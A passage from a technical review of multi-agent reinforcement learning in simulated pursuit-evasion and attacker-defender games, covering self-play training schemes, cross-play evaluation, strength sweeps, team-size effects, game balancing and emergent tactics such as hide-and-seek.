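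All of this applies to games with one player on each side. In the matching-pennies game between two teams, even the averages can end up away from the equilibrium.

### Four meanings of "stable"

When researchers call training stable, they may mean any of four things:

- Steady rewards. The total reward per game stops changing. But the players who circle the gates score 65% on every lap, so a learning curve smoothed over whole laps would be flat. Swings in the reward, like those in Gonultas and Isler's robot-car chase, don't show that training has failed either. In fictitious play the result jumps between 0%, 60% and 100% while the averages close in on the equilibrium.
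- Steady win rates. Each side keeps winning the same share of games against its current opponent. This can happen because nothing is changing, because both sides are improving, or because both are getting worse.
- Steady behaviour. The policies themselves stop changing. A defender that always guards gate 1 is as steady as possible, and also easy to beat.
- Low exploitability. No opponent, including one that trains specially for the purpose, can do much better than the value of the game. The policy may still drift, since a game can have several equilibrium strategies.

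Only low exploitability gives much evidence about how an agent will do against opponents it has never met. It also takes the most computation to check, because each policy needs a newly trained challenger.

Cross-play takes less computation. Researchers save checkpoints (copies of both policies) during training and let every saved pursuer play every saved evader. If the pursuers are improving, later ones should beat the old evaders at least as often as earlier ones did. If the players are cycling through the same strategies, a pursuer's results will rise and fall from one evader to the next. Cross-play can reveal weaknesses but can't rule them out, because it only tests policies against opponents that training produced.

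Those opponents can be weak as a group. Lu and colleagues also played their pursuers against evaders that PSRO had trained on the ten test maps. The pursuers had never seen these maps, but they caught the PSRO evaders in every game. The exact evader escaped the same pursuers in 15% of games on average, so the PSRO evaders had missed some ways of escaping, despite training against a population of opponents.

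### Choosing whom to train against

The simplest training scheme is naive self-play, in which both agents learn at the same time, each against the other's latest policy. In alternate freezing, one agent's policy stays fixed while the other trains against it, and then they swap. This removes the non-stationarity within each stage. But each agent still responds only to the latest opponent, as in the table of best responses at the gates, and may forget how to beat earlier ones.

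Fictitious self-play adapts fictitious play to neural networks. The agent trains against opponents drawn uniformly at random from a pool of past policies. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many of these games are wasted because the opponents are too weak or too strong to teach the agent anything. Prioritised fictitious self-play therefore draws harder opponents more often. Gavin and Bronz give each past opponent a weight of (1 − x)², where x is the agent's score against it. They use these weights for half of the training games and play the other half against the latest opponent, so that the agent keeps up with it.

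A pursuer scores more for a quick catch than for a slow one. It gets the full score if the evader crashes and nothing if the pursuer itself crashes or the evader gets away. An evader that often crashes is therefore an easy opponent, and the pursuers rarely face it.

Other versions put less weight on the hardest opponents. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, make the probability proportional to the learner's recent failure rate against each opponent, and reserve a tenth of the games for equal sampling. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, use squared failure rates for 30% of the games and equal sampling for the other 70%. Suppose the pool holds three past opponents, which the learner beats in 90%, 50% and 10% of games. It would then meet them in these proportions:

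| Rule | Opponent it beats 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Gavin and Bronz (prioritised half only) | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| Tang and colleagues | 9% | 33% | 57% |
| Sánchez Roncero and colleagues | 24% | 30% | 46% |

Prioritising can also make the pursuer worse against some evaders. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues put three scripted evaders into one entry of the pool, with one shared score. One hovered and the other two flew in circles or figures of eight. As the pursuer got better at catching the moving ones, the shared score rose, so the pursuer trained against all three less often and became worse at catching the hovering one. Giving the hovering evader its own entry fixed this.

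### Two drones that learn together

The *AgilePE* study compares naive, fictitious and prioritised fictitious self-play on the same task. One drone, the pursuer, tries to keep another, the evader, in view inside an arena of 6 by 6 by 3 metres, while the evader tries to get out of view. There is no target, so the pursuer is the attacker. The evader counts as in view when it is within 3 metres of the pursuer and inside its 60-degree cone of vision, and the result of a game is the fraction of time the evader is in view. Each role received the same amount of practice under all three schemes.

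Tang and colleagues ran naive self-play three times from different random starting points, called seeds, and made full cross-play tables for two of these runs. They saved policies throughout roughly 30,000 updates. The pursuer's results were as follows:

| Pursuer | Evader | In view, first run | In view, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | Before self-play | 16% | 16% |
| Update 10,000 | Update 10,000 | 73% | 71% |
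| Update 20,000 | Update 10,000 | 55% | 46% |
| Final | Update 10,000 | 54% | 43% |
| Final | Final | 91% | 79% |

The final pursuer did worse against the evader from update 10,000 than the pursuer from that update had done. It had adapted to its current opponent and lost some of its skill against an older one. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would miss this loss and conclude that the pursuer had improved enormously.

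The evader had probably become worse too. Against a simple scripted pursuer, it was in view about 10% of the time before self-play, 4% after 2,000 updates and 12% at the end, so it learned its best policy for this opponent early and then lost it. This test can't distinguish good evaders from very good ones, because the scripted pursuer flies at no more than half a metre per second and rarely keeps anyone in view.

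The two schemes with a pool of past opponents retained old skills better. Their later pursuers did well against many earlier evaders, though not uniformly, and their evaders were in the scripted pursuer's view only 5% to 6% of the time after 30,000 updates. But when Tang and colleagues played the final policies from all three schemes against one another, naive self-play did best on average in both roles. Its pursuers did best only against evaders from naive self-play, however, while pursuers from prioritised self-play did best against the other two groups of evaders.

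This comparison used only two runs per scheme. Against a scripted evader, the pursuers averaged 85% with naive self-play, 83% with fictitious and 87% with prioritised. The standard deviation between runs of the same scheme was 4 to 7 percentage points, so another pair of seeds could easily change the order.

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They also trained one drone to chase another of equal ability, but the pursuer had to come within 10 centimetres. They compared alternate freezing against the latest opponent with two schemes that used a pool, equal sampling and prioritised sampling, and ran each three times. To score a scheme, they played its final pursuer and evader against the final policies from the other two schemes and took the lower of the two win rates. The latest-opponent scheme scored 0.27, equal sampling 0.40 and prioritised sampling 0.59. The scores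 fell to 0.15, 0.19 and 0.44, in the same order, when the drones started from a wider range of positions.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Alternate freezing gives an agent 50 million steps against one fixed set of opponents, long enough to specialise, while in naive self-play the opponent changes with every update. Taking the lower of two win rates also gives a low score to a scheme that produces one strong role and one weak one, whereas Tang and colleagues averaged over opponents for each role separately. With two or three seeds each, neither study settles whether a pool helps in general, but they agree that agents who train only against the latest opponent lose skills they once had.

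### When one role is much easier

*An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues, 2026) trains two identical simulated humanoid robots to play tag. A single neural network controls both, with an input indicating whether the robot is chasing or fleeing. The pursuer, or attacker, wins by coming within half a metre of the evader, which wins if time runs out. If a robot falls over or leaves the arena, the game ends and that robot takes a penalty.

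Although the two agents had equal bodies, the pursuer's role was much easier to learn. When the network practised both roles equally, the pursuer was winning consistently after several hundred rounds of training. An evader that always loses gets almost no information about which of its actions were better, so the training collapsed.

Hogg and colleagues solved this by changing how often the network practises each role. The two roles start with equal shares of practice. After every round, the evader's share goes up by 0.05 if the evader has won fewer than half of the games, and goes down otherwise. The two roles then stayed much closer in strength. Because this rule pushes the win rate towards one half, a win rate near one half doesn't show whether the game itself is balanced.

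The opponents came from a pool of 32 earlier copies of the network and a robot that did nothing, with the same (1 − x)² weights that Gavin and Bronz use. Hogg and colleagues measured progress with chess-style Elo ratings and set the untrained network at zero. The rating rose steeply over the first 5,000 or so rounds, then stayed near 1200 for the rest of a run of more than 40,000. A player rated 1200 points above another should win about 99.9% of their games, so the robots had learned to play. Once the rating levelled off, new versions were on average no better than the ones they replaced.

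The agents' behaviour was still changing. In cross-play, the pursuer from round 19,000 did better against earlier evaders than its predecessors had, and the evaders from rounds 39,000 to 43,000 did better against earlier pursuers. Hogg and colleagues interpret this as the two roles trading advantages. An Elo rating can't show such exchanges because it combines both roles in one number, so a network that gets better at fleeing and worse at chasing may keep the same rating. Elo also can't represent cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equally often, all three get the same rating, as if they were evenly matched.

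This was a single simulated run with one seed. It shows that behaviour can change while the rating stays flat, but not how often this happens or whether a second run would produce a similar pattern of exchanges.

### How arms races end

Biologists had the same question about predators and prey. *MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a platform for pursuit games on a grid, takes up Richard Dawkins and John Krebs's list of four ways an arms race can end: one side drives the other to extinction, one side reaches the best it can do before the other does, the two reach an equilibrium, or they go round in cycles. The tag game without adjusted practice comes closest to extinction, and the best responses at the gates form a cycle.

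Sun and colleagues also note that a predator's success rate may not rise during an arms race because the prey improves too, so the win rate between current opponents is a poor measure of progress. They add that the game limits what players can learn from each other. For example, agents can't learn to use tools by competing in a pursuit game that has none.

The experiments that go with the platform are in a doctoral thesis, Sun (2023), in *Multi-agent Coordination Algorithms for Pursuit-Evasion*. Eight pursuers, again the attackers, chased 30 evaders on a 40 by 40 grid, and the two sides took turns to train for 30 generations. Sun compared three schemes:

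1. Both sides trained only against the opponent's latest policy. The evaders' results against a given generation of pursuers rose and fell from generation to generation, as skills appeared, vanished and came back.
2. The pursuers trained against all past evaders, and the evaders only against the latest pursuers. The cycles were weaker.
3. Both sides trained against all past opponents. Once the evaders had learned to deal with a generation of pursuers, they kept that skill, and the cycles disappeared.

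The swings in training performance shrank over the 30 generations but grew again when Sun continued to about 100. The humanoid tag run, three years later, also kept producing new behaviour long after its rating had gone flat. Training can therefore appear to have settled when a study stops during a quiet period.

Sun also found that evaders gain more from this kind of training than pursuers do. For comparison, she trained some pursuers against evaders that moved at random, and tested all the agents against opponents from every generation. The pursuers from the arms race did not do significantly better than those trained against random evaders. For evaders, the choice of training opponent made a large difference. Those that had faced only random pursuers did worst, those that had faced one well-trained set of pursuers did better, and those from the arms race did best. A pursuer can learn most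 of what it needs by chasing anything that moves, but an evader learns nothing useful from a pursuer that doesn't chase it properly.

This fits the tag game, where the robots learned to chase first. The result may depend on the set-up, though. Sun's evaders outnumbered the pursuers almost four to one and had a large grid to spread out on, so a pursuer could do well by catching the careless ones. Simple chasing would work less well against a single evader that is as fast as its pursuer.

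### Letting one learner anticipate the other

Changing how much each role practises can help the weaker side, and so can changing how that side learns. In *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), one agent, the leader, takes into account how the other, the follower, will respond to each change in the leader's policy. The follower learns in the ordinary way.

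Let J be the payoff that the leader wants to raise and the follower wants to lower, and let x and y be the numbers that define their policies. An ordinary learner moves x in the direction ∂J/∂x, as if y were fixed. The leader uses

∂J/∂x − (∂²J/∂x∂y) (∂²J/∂y²)⁻¹ (∂J/∂y),

where the second term estimates how the follower's best response will shift when x changes, and what that will do to the payoff.

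In the game J = xy + 0.1y², the solution is x = y = 0. The ordinary gradient for x is y, and the follower moves y in the direction −(x + 0.2y). If both follow these rules, they circle the solution many times and approach it slowly, because x keeps moving in the same direction until y changes sign. The leader's formula instead gives x the gradient y − (x + 0.2y)/0.2 = −5x. The terms in y cancel, so x moves straight towards zero.

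In a zero-sum game, a player can't guarantee itself more than the value of the game by committing to a strategy first, and it may get less. An attacker that had to announce one gate would succeed at most 60% of the time, instead of 71%. The two agents in these experiments still act simultaneously during play, so any advantage for the leader must come from how they learn.

Yang and colleagues tested this with two carts joined by a spring, each balancing a pole. The agents try to topple each other's pole, and the score is how long one keeps balancing after the other has failed. They trained four pairs with each method and played every first agent against every second agent 20 times, for 320 games. With equal strength and ordinary training, the first agent's average score was 49.8, and single games ranged from −877 to 920. When the first agent was the leader, its average rose to 135, and the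 second agent never won by more than 87.

The researchers then limited the first agent to 30% of the second agent's force. With ordinary training, the first agent did much worse than its opponent. As the leader, it did about as well as its opponent, with an average score of 4.57. Single games still ranged from −852 to 751, so that average combines many one-sided games in both directions. It is also not a precise measure, since there were only four seeds and two agents of equal strength averaged 49.8. Still, the leader made up for most or all of a large physical handicap.

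The leader's update takes about 7.5 times as much computing as an ordinary one, but total training time only roughly doubles because most of that time is spent playing games. The leader also needs access to the follower's network during training.

The results were less clear-cut in a fencing game, in which one robot arm tries to touch a target area with a sword and another tries to block it. The defender can score only when the attacker attacks, so if the attacker learns to hold back to avoid penalties, both sides have little to learn from. Yang and colleagues trained 70 attackers, ten for each of seven settings, and played each one 100 times against a strong hand-written defender. The two best attackers came from settings in which the attacker was the leader. They had learned to lure the defender into a position from which its arm was slow to move, and then strike. In every setting, though,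 a large share of the attackers attacked rarely and scored close to zero.

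## How attacker strength changes who wins in simulation

In the cart game, Yang and colleagues tried one handicap, 30% of the opponent's force. To find the strength at which the winner changes, researchers need to run a sweep, varying one advantage in steps while keeping everything else fixed. They can train new agents at each step, which measures how much the advantage is worth to agents that have adapted to it, or reuse agents trained at one setting, which measures how well those agents cope with a change. The two methods can give very different results.

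### A chase with momentum

Xiong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamics Perspective of Pursuit-Evasion Games of Intelligent Agents*, simulated one pursuer chasing one evader on an open field. The game has no target, so the pursuer is the attacker, and it wins by coming within 0.5 units of the evader. Each player can accelerate in any direction, up to its own maximum, and drag slows it in proportion to its speed. With the paper's drag coefficient, a player's top speed is twice its maximum acceleration, so the ratio of the two players' maximum accelerations is also their speed ratio ν.

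They compared learned play with scripted rules from an earlier study. The scripted pursuer always pushes as hard as it can towards the evader's current position. The scripted evader runs straight away until the pursuer is close, then pushes at right angles to the line between them. With a start 12 units apart and a limit of 20 seconds, the scripted pursuer makes a capture if its maximum acceleration a_P satisfies roughly

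a_P > 1.4 a_E + 0.6,

where a_E is the evader's maximum acceleration. After both sides have learned by playing each other, the condition is roughly

a_P > 1.023 a_E + 0.275.

For an evader with a_E = 2, the scripted pursuer needs 3.4 and the learned one needs 2.32. In terms of speed, ν must be 1.7 and 1.16 respectively. The surplus the pursuer needs over the evader falls from 1.4 to 0.32, so more than three quarters of the scripted pursuer's surplus was making up for its crude pursuit.

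Some single chases, from a start only 4 units apart, help to explain the change. The pursuer's maximum acceleration was 4 in all of them:

| Pursuer | Evader | Result for a_E = 2 | Result for a_E = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Scripted | Capture | Escape |
| Scripted | Learned | Escape | – |
| Learned | Scripted | – | Capture after 3.7 seconds |
| Learned | Learned | Capture | Capture after 4.0 seconds |

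The scripted pursuer arrives too fast to follow a sudden turn. The learned evader exploits this by braking just before it turns, and escapes a scripted pursuer with twice its top speed. The learned pursuer also slows down for the turn, so the dodge gains the evader only a fraction of a second. Much of the evader's advantage from agility had depended on the pursuer overshooting.

What remains of the gap may owe more to the clock than to agility. If both players start from rest, a player who pushes in one direction for 20 seconds covers about 36 times its maximum acceleration. A pursuer directly behind a fleeing evader therefore gains 36(a_P − a_E), and it must gain 11.5 to come within reach. That takes a surplus of about 0.32, however strong the evader is. The last column of this table adds 0.32 to the evader's acceleration:

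| a_E | Needed, both scripted | Needed, both learned | Needed if the evader just runs straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 3.34 | 3.32 |

The learned line is almost the same as the one the time limit alone would produce. An evader that escapes a slightly faster pursuer in this sweep could have done so without dodging. With a 40-second limit, the same calculation gives a surplus of 0.15, so a longer game would probably have moved the learned line closer to equal strength. That would agree with the proofs that, when players have no momentum, a faster pursuer on an open field always catches a slower evader.

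Both lines apply to a single starting layout, and the layout can change who wins. By the scripted line, a pursuer needs an acceleration of 3.96 to catch an evader with 2.4, so a pursuer with 4 should just succeed, yet the scripted evader escaped from the closer start. (It also began its turn at a slightly different distance.) Xiong and colleagues warn that their learned strategies may be over-fitted to the game in which they trained. The drone experiments of 2025 and 2026, in which pursuers lost skill against older evaders, give that warning some support. When training fails to converge, Xiong and colleagues change the settings and run it again, which leaves open how good an agent must be before its result counts.

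### Changing one limit at a time

Gonultas and Isler kept the agents fixed and changed their bodies. They first measured how often their robot car, again the attacker, caught the runner at the default settings, over 250 games for each pairing:

| Runner | Pure pursuit | Learned car |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 77% | 96% |
| Flees when it sees the car | 30% | 63% |
| Hides in a corner until it sees the car | 33% | 62% |
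| Learned | 1% | 58% |

Much as in the 2021 chase, a learned runner makes a simple pursuer almost useless, and a learned pursuer recovers most of the loss. Because rewards kept swinging during training, Gonultas and Isler selected the two best agents by saving copies every 250 games, playing each against 64 randomly chosen opponents from other stages of training, and keeping the most successful.

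They then varied one limit at a time without retraining and measured how long the runner lasted. They tested the car against the runner that flees on sight, and the learned runner against the learned car.

- A wider field of view and a longer sensing range both helped the car.
- Extra top speed helped the car only a little. Above 4 metres per second it crosses the whole arena in less than five seconds, and its brakes are no better than before. At 2.5 metres per second it needs about 1.6 metres to stop, and at 4 it needs 4 metres.
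- A longer sensing range did little for the runner, which preferred to hide near a corner and moved only when the car came to check.
- Extra speed helped the runner quickly until it passed the car's default top speed of 2.5 metres per second, and added little after that. Even a runner with a clear physical advantage still trapped itself in corners and lost.

These results differ from the proofs for the homicidal chauffeur, where a faster car with the same turning circle never needs a longer reach to catch the runner. That game has no walls, and its solution gives the best play for each speed. The learned car still drove as it had learned to at 2.5 metres per second, so it gained little from the extra speed. A car retrained at 4 metres per second might have gained more. The learned car could use better sight more easily, because seeing the runner more often requires no new way of driving.

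Speed can also change how a player gets its information. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025) studies a learned pursuer that decides when to communicate, and varies how fast the evader is relative to the pursuer. With two of the three learning methods, pursuers relied more on communication as the evader became faster, although speed explained only 37% and 52% of the variation. The third method showed no trend. Information goes out of date sooner when the evader is faster, so a pursuer that doesn't communicate more has probably not learned what the information is worth.

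### A game with a known threshold

In most of these simulations the true threshold is unknown, so an unexpected result could come from the game itself or from poor learning. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using an attacker-defender game that mathematicians had already solved.

There is no chase in it. The attacker has pieces on a ladder with levels from 0 to K and wins if one piece reaches level K. Each turn, the attacker divides its pieces into two groups. The defender destroys one group, and every piece in the other moves up a level. The defender wins by destroying everything. The attacker's strength is the potential of the position,

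φ = Σ nᵢ · 2^−(K−i),

where nᵢ is the number of pieces on level i. A piece counts 1 at the top, one half a level below, one quarter below that, and so on. This is its chance of reaching the top if the defender chooses at random. Joel Spencer proved in 1994 that the defender can always win if φ is below 1 and the attacker can always win if φ is 1 or more.

If the total potential φ starts below 1, the defender can win by always destroying the group with the higher potential. The surviving group has at most half the total, and moving up a level doubles its potential, so φ never rises. A single piece at the top would have potential 1, so no piece can get there. With K = 3, seven pieces on the bottom level have φ = 7/8. The attacker can split them 4 and 3, then split the surviving three 2 and 1, but the defender destroys the last piece on the next turn. Eight pieces have φ = 1, and the attacker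 wins with even splits, which leave four pieces, then two, then one at the top.

Raghu and colleagues trained defenders with three standard learning algorithms at starting potentials below 1, where a perfect defender always wins. The trained defenders did worse as the potential approached 1 and as the ladder grew longer. DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, was the steadiest of the three algorithms. A network with no hidden layers can represent the winning rule, which is a weighted sum of the pieces, but two of the algorithms learned it worse with such a network than with a deeper one. Some trained defenders destroyed an empty group and let a lone piece climb, more often on long ladders.

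The threshold for the attacker to win seemed to depend on how it trained. With K = 15 and φ = 1.1, an attacker that trained alone against a perfect defender learned to win, but it lost when attacker and defender learned together. A learning defender can't be better than a perfect one, so the attacker must have lost because of its own play.

The attacker has little room for error near the threshold. At φ = 1.1, it must give both groups a potential of at least 0.5 to keep a winning position, so neither can have more than 0.6. If it splits the pieces 0.7 and 0.4, a good defender destroys the 0.7 group, the rest doubles to 0.8, and the attacker loses its winning position for good. Raghu and colleagues simplified the attacker's task by having it choose only one level. The simulation put the pieces above that level in one group and those below in the other, and divided the pieces at that level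 as evenly as possible. The attacker still lost, so a simulated sweep of this game would have put the threshold above 1.1 for that ladder.

Known solutions also let researchers count mistakes. A second network, trained to copy the correct move in each position, chose the right group more often than the reinforcement learner did. Yet the reinforcement learner won more games because it made fewer mistakes that turned a won position into a lost one. A strength sweep records only who wins, so it would rank these two players in the opposite order from a test of single moves.

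A defender trained only against the perfect attacker, starting at φ = 0.95, did worse against an attacker that splits its pieces unevenly, although that attacker is in theory easier to beat. This is probably because an almost even split of 0.95 leaves both groups below one half, so either choice is safe and the defender has little reason to learn which group is larger. Defenders trained with a learning attacker did better against the uneven one. The best results came from using one network for both sides. The network learned to judge which of two groups has more potential, and the attacker used it repeatedly to find an even split.

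These results are from 2018, and researchers have since improved the algorithms. But learned players still fall short of the exact answer where one is available. For example, the pursuers that Lu and colleagues trained in 2025 fell short on unseen maps.

### More players on both sides

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game*, increased the size of both teams together. Attackers fly towards a dome, and defenders start inside it and try to intercept them. For one attacker against one defender, they derived an equilibrium in which both fly straight at full speed to the point on the dome where the attacker has the largest lead. The barrier for a given defender position is a closed surface, and an attacker that starts inside this surface gets past the defender.

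In simulation, each side did worse when it alone departed from the equilibrium. The proof assumes that the attacker is no faster than the defender, but the simulated attacker has a speed of 1.0 and the defender 0.8, so the speed ratio ν is 1.25. Unless the labels are swapped, the simulation tests a case that the proof doesn't cover.

The team games add wind, 16 types of flight control and a penalty for collisions between defenders. Each defender gets one attacker to intercept, and only the defenders learn. To keep the learning manageable, each defender's network takes in the average of its neighbours' actions instead of each action separately. This average is the "mean field" in the paper's title. Teams of 10, 20, 30 and 50 defenders trained against equal numbers of attackers. As teams grew, interception rates fell and collisions rose for every learning method tested. At 20 against 20, the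 paper's method intercepted 65.75% of attackers, compared with 42.08% for an older mean-field method.

This decline must come from crowding and from the difficulty of learning with so many neighbours, and the sweep can't separate the two. Geometry can't explain it, because defenders who never collided and always played well could split 50 against 50 into five games of ten against ten, so the larger game would be no harder. The attackers are also no stronger in the larger games. Changing only the learning method moved the result by more than 23 percentage points at a fixed team size, so a "threshold" read off these curves would depend heavily on which algorithm trained the defenders.

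*HH-MAPPO* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulates unequal teams. The target is a mobile ground vehicle that decides how many defending drones to launch. Attacking drones keep arriving at random moments, and the game ends if one of them catches the vehicle. The defenders are faster (ν = 0.8) but have limited energy, while the attackers never run out. A higher-level network assigns each defender an attacker, and a lower-level network steers. For comparison, Huang and colleagues also combined learned steering with a fixed rule that finds the best one-to-one assignment. The table gives the percentage of attackers intercepted, averaged over five training runs. The team sizes are maximums.

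| Defenders and attackers | Scripted attackers, learned assignment | Scripted attackers, fixed rule | Learned attackers, learned assignment | Learned attackers, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 93.6 | 77.8 | 93.2 | 92.6 |
| 5 and 7 | 84.8 | 68.0 | 93.6 | 88.0 |
| 3 and 5 | 79.5 | 65.9 | 96.0 | 79.8 |
| 3 and 7 | 80.8 | 57.8 | 86.1 | 77.2 |

Against scripted attackers, two extra defenders gained about 14 points when there were up to five attackers and 4 points when there were up to seven. Against learned attackers, they gained 7.5 points with up to seven attackers and lost almost 3 with up to five, a loss about as large as the spread between training runs. The benefit of extra defenders therefore depends on the kind of opponent, and in one case it disappears. These figures don't give a fixed value per defender, whereas Otte and Groß could say exactly how much perimeter each extra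 defender is worth.

Learned attackers were also easier to stop than scripted ones in most cases. Huang and colleagues suggest that the scripted attackers fly smooth, direct paths, while the learned ones waver because both sides were changing during training. The right-hand half of the table therefore doesn't show the effect of facing a stronger attacker.

An interception rate also differs from a win rate. A team that stops four out of five attackers has an interception rate of 80%, but it loses the game if the fifth reaches the vehicle.

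Some of the other changes had larger effects than team size:

- With a starting energy of 30 for each defender, down from 100, the interception rate in the five-against-five game fell from 93.6% to 70.0%. Huang and colleagues trained new defenders for each energy limit.
- Changing how often attackers arrive made little difference. The same policy intercepted 97.8% at half the usual rate and 94.0% at one and a half times the rate.
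- On a map twice as long in each direction, the same policy intercepted only 31.3%. Nobody's speed had changed, but defenders had farther to fly on the same energy and had never seen such distances.
- Halving one weight in the training reward, the one for launching the right number of defenders, cut the rate from 93.6% to 66.5%. That is almost twice the loss from having three defenders instead of five.

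More pursuers can also make up for limited sight. In the graph chase where pursuers see only two steps ahead, Lu and colleagues increased the number of learned pursuers, here the attackers, from two to four and then six. Their average success rate against the exact evader across ten maps rose from 73% to 95% and then 99%. It rose most on the hardest maps, from 25% to 99% and then 100% on the Bund, and from 20% to 74% and then 94% around the Sagrada Família. Two pursuers with full sight and perfect play could always win on these maps, so the extra pursuers compensated for limited sight and imperfect learning. The larger teams weren't tested against the challenger trained to beat the two pursuers, so these results may overstate how robust they are.

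Obstacles can matter more than speed or numbers. In *AMBUSH* (2026), slower pursuers hunt a faster evader among walls. On an open field, a single slower pursuer never catches an evader that keeps running, but the paper gives conditions that guarantee capture regardless of speed. The evader must be inside a ring of obstacles and gaps, and there must be at least as many pursuers as gaps. Each pursuer's reach must be at least half the width of the widest gap, so that it can block any gap by standing in the middle, and long enough to leave no holes between pursuers as they sweep inwards. When these conditions are not met, the result depends on what the evader does, and the planner compares possible ambushes by simulating them against an evader that moves at random, 1.2 times as fast as each pursuer (ν ≈ 0.83).

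Simulated results match proved ones most closely when the players follow the strategies in the proof. For one defender facing a queue of attackers, Pourghorban and Maity's simulated catch rate fell between their two proved bounds, but their players did not have to learn their strategies. The learned teams above face wind, energy limits or partial sight, conditions for which there are no proved bounds to compare with their results.

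### Balancing a game

A designer may want to choose the two sides' strengths so that neither has an advantage. The humanoid tag experiment kept win rates near one half by giving the weaker role more practice, without changing the game. In *Towards Balanced Wargames*, Raj, McKendrick and colleagues (2026) tried to adjust the game instead. The team, from Michigan State University and the defence company Northrop Grumman, built a simulator in which the offence sends aircraft and missiles towards a shoreline and the defence tries to shoot them down.

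An offence strategy consists of seven numbers that set how many attackers of each type to send and how fast they fly. A defence strategy has 15, including the number of launchers, their range and how they choose targets. Each side wants to spend little compared with the other. The offence also wants to do a lot of damage, and the defence wants to limit it.

The strategies come from co-evolution, a form of search modelled on natural selection. The computer keeps a population of strategies for each side, plays every offence against every defence, keeps the better ones, recombines and alters them, and repeats. The two sides adapt in turn, as in alternate freezing. Because each side has two goals, the search produces a set of strategies for each, none of which can be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other. It ended with 13 strategies for the offence and 24 for the defence, which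 makes 312 pairings.

Before this search, Raj and colleagues adjusted the price of each item so that the best costs each side could achieve if it controlled both players were equally far from zero. A fast aircraft ended up at 304 and a high-flying one at 23. These prices are a kind of handicap because spending counts in the score, but they do not change speed or firepower.

The defence won most of the counted pairings, even though the two sides' best cases were equal. To decide who won each pairing, Raj and colleagues gave each side its own rule for combining cost and damage. At first the offence's rule weighed the two equally and the defence's considered only damage. They then counted the pairings in which at least one rule produced a winner and the other did not contradict it. The balance indicator is the difference between the two sides' wins divided by their total, so 0 means an even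 game and 1 means that one side always wins. The defence won 63 and the offence 10, which gives 53/73, or 0.726.

They then changed the rules for judging a win:

| Stage | Offence wins | Defence wins | Pairings left out | Balance indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 10 | 63 | 239 | 0.726 |
| Offence counts damage about 1.4 times as much as cost | 94 | 63 | 155 | 0.197 |
| Defence also counts cost, about a fifth as much as damage | 94 | 94 | 124 | 0 |

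An optimisation method chose the two weightings, with the constraint that at most half of the pairings could be left out. Every row uses the same 312 simulated battles. The indicator reached zero because the two sides changed what they counted as success, while neither side became faster, better armed or more numerous.

This is reasonable if the new weightings describe what real players want, and a designer could encourage those weightings through the scoring rules. But a commander who cares only about preventing damage would still face the original game. The balance also leaves out 124 pairings, about 40% of the total, in which each side lost under its own rule.

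## Strategies that learned attackers and defenders develop

Win rates and thresholds don't show how the players win. The agents in these studies earn rewards for catching, escaping or surviving, and nobody tells them to flank an opponent or block its path. When such manoeuvres appear, researchers usually notice them on video, name them and then try to count them. The name can overstate what the agents are doing, and the count can include moves that don't fit the name.

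### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. The seekers, who are the attackers, try to get the hiders in view. Players can move the arena's boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but neither side gets a reward for touching them.

In three training runs, play went through six stages. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. The hiders then built shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders responded by putting the ramps out of reach beforehand. The seekers then learned to ride on top of boxes to the shelter, and the hiders learned to lock every box beforehand.

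Baker and colleagues tracked these stages by measuring how far the players moved the objects and how many they locked. They warned that such totals are ambiguous, because the distance a box travels doesn't show which way it went. They also found fewer stages when the arena varied less from one game to the next, so the number of strategies depended partly on the game's design as well as on the competition. Later studies have worked more on defining tactics precisely enough to count them.

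### Counting tactics

*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) defines four tactics that a program can detect. The game's board has ten lanes, each 30 tiles long. Four defenders at one end can move between lanes and shoot along the lane they are in. The attacker acts only through units it designs, choosing each one's lane, health, damage, speed and range. Creating units uses up a limited supply of energy. Each unit follows a fixed rule, walking down its lane and stopping to attack any defender in that lane and within range. The attacker wins when a unit reaches the defenders' edge or a defender runs out of health. The attacker wins every training game, so more skilled defenders are those that last longer.

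Both sides learned together for 500 games, and Hill averaged the results over 100 runs. The program counted the tactics as follows:

- Tandem: the attacker sends a unit into a lane where it sent one on the previous step.
- Flanking: within two steps, the attacker sends units into the outer lanes on both sides of the board.
- Spreading: no two defenders share a lane for at least five steps.
- Focusing: at least three defenders share a lane for at least two steps.

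The table gives the share of games in which each tactic appeared. The numbers in brackets are uses per 100 steps, calculated by dividing average uses per game by average game length.

| Tactic | Both sides learned together | Learned against a random opponent | Both sides random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem (attacker) | 98.2% (9.7) | 21.2% (2.3) | 6.7% (0.5) |
| Flanking (attacker) | 94.0% (5.8) | 13.7% (1.3) | 10.3% (0.7) |
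| Spreading (defenders) | 92.6% (4.3) | 13.2% (0.09) | 0.8% (0.05) |
| Focusing (defenders) | 81.4% (3.6) | 9.3% (0.05) | 0.5% (0.05) |

Games between two trained sides lasted 83 steps on average, compared with 19 for games between random players, so tactics had more than four times as long to appear. The rates per 100 steps correct for this, and the gap is still large. The attacker trained against random defenders won in 14 steps on average. It used tandem attacks nearly five times as often per step as a random attacker, so it learned part of this habit without serious opposition. Defenders trained against a random attacker survived for 216 steps and used their two tactics hardly more often per step than random defenders.

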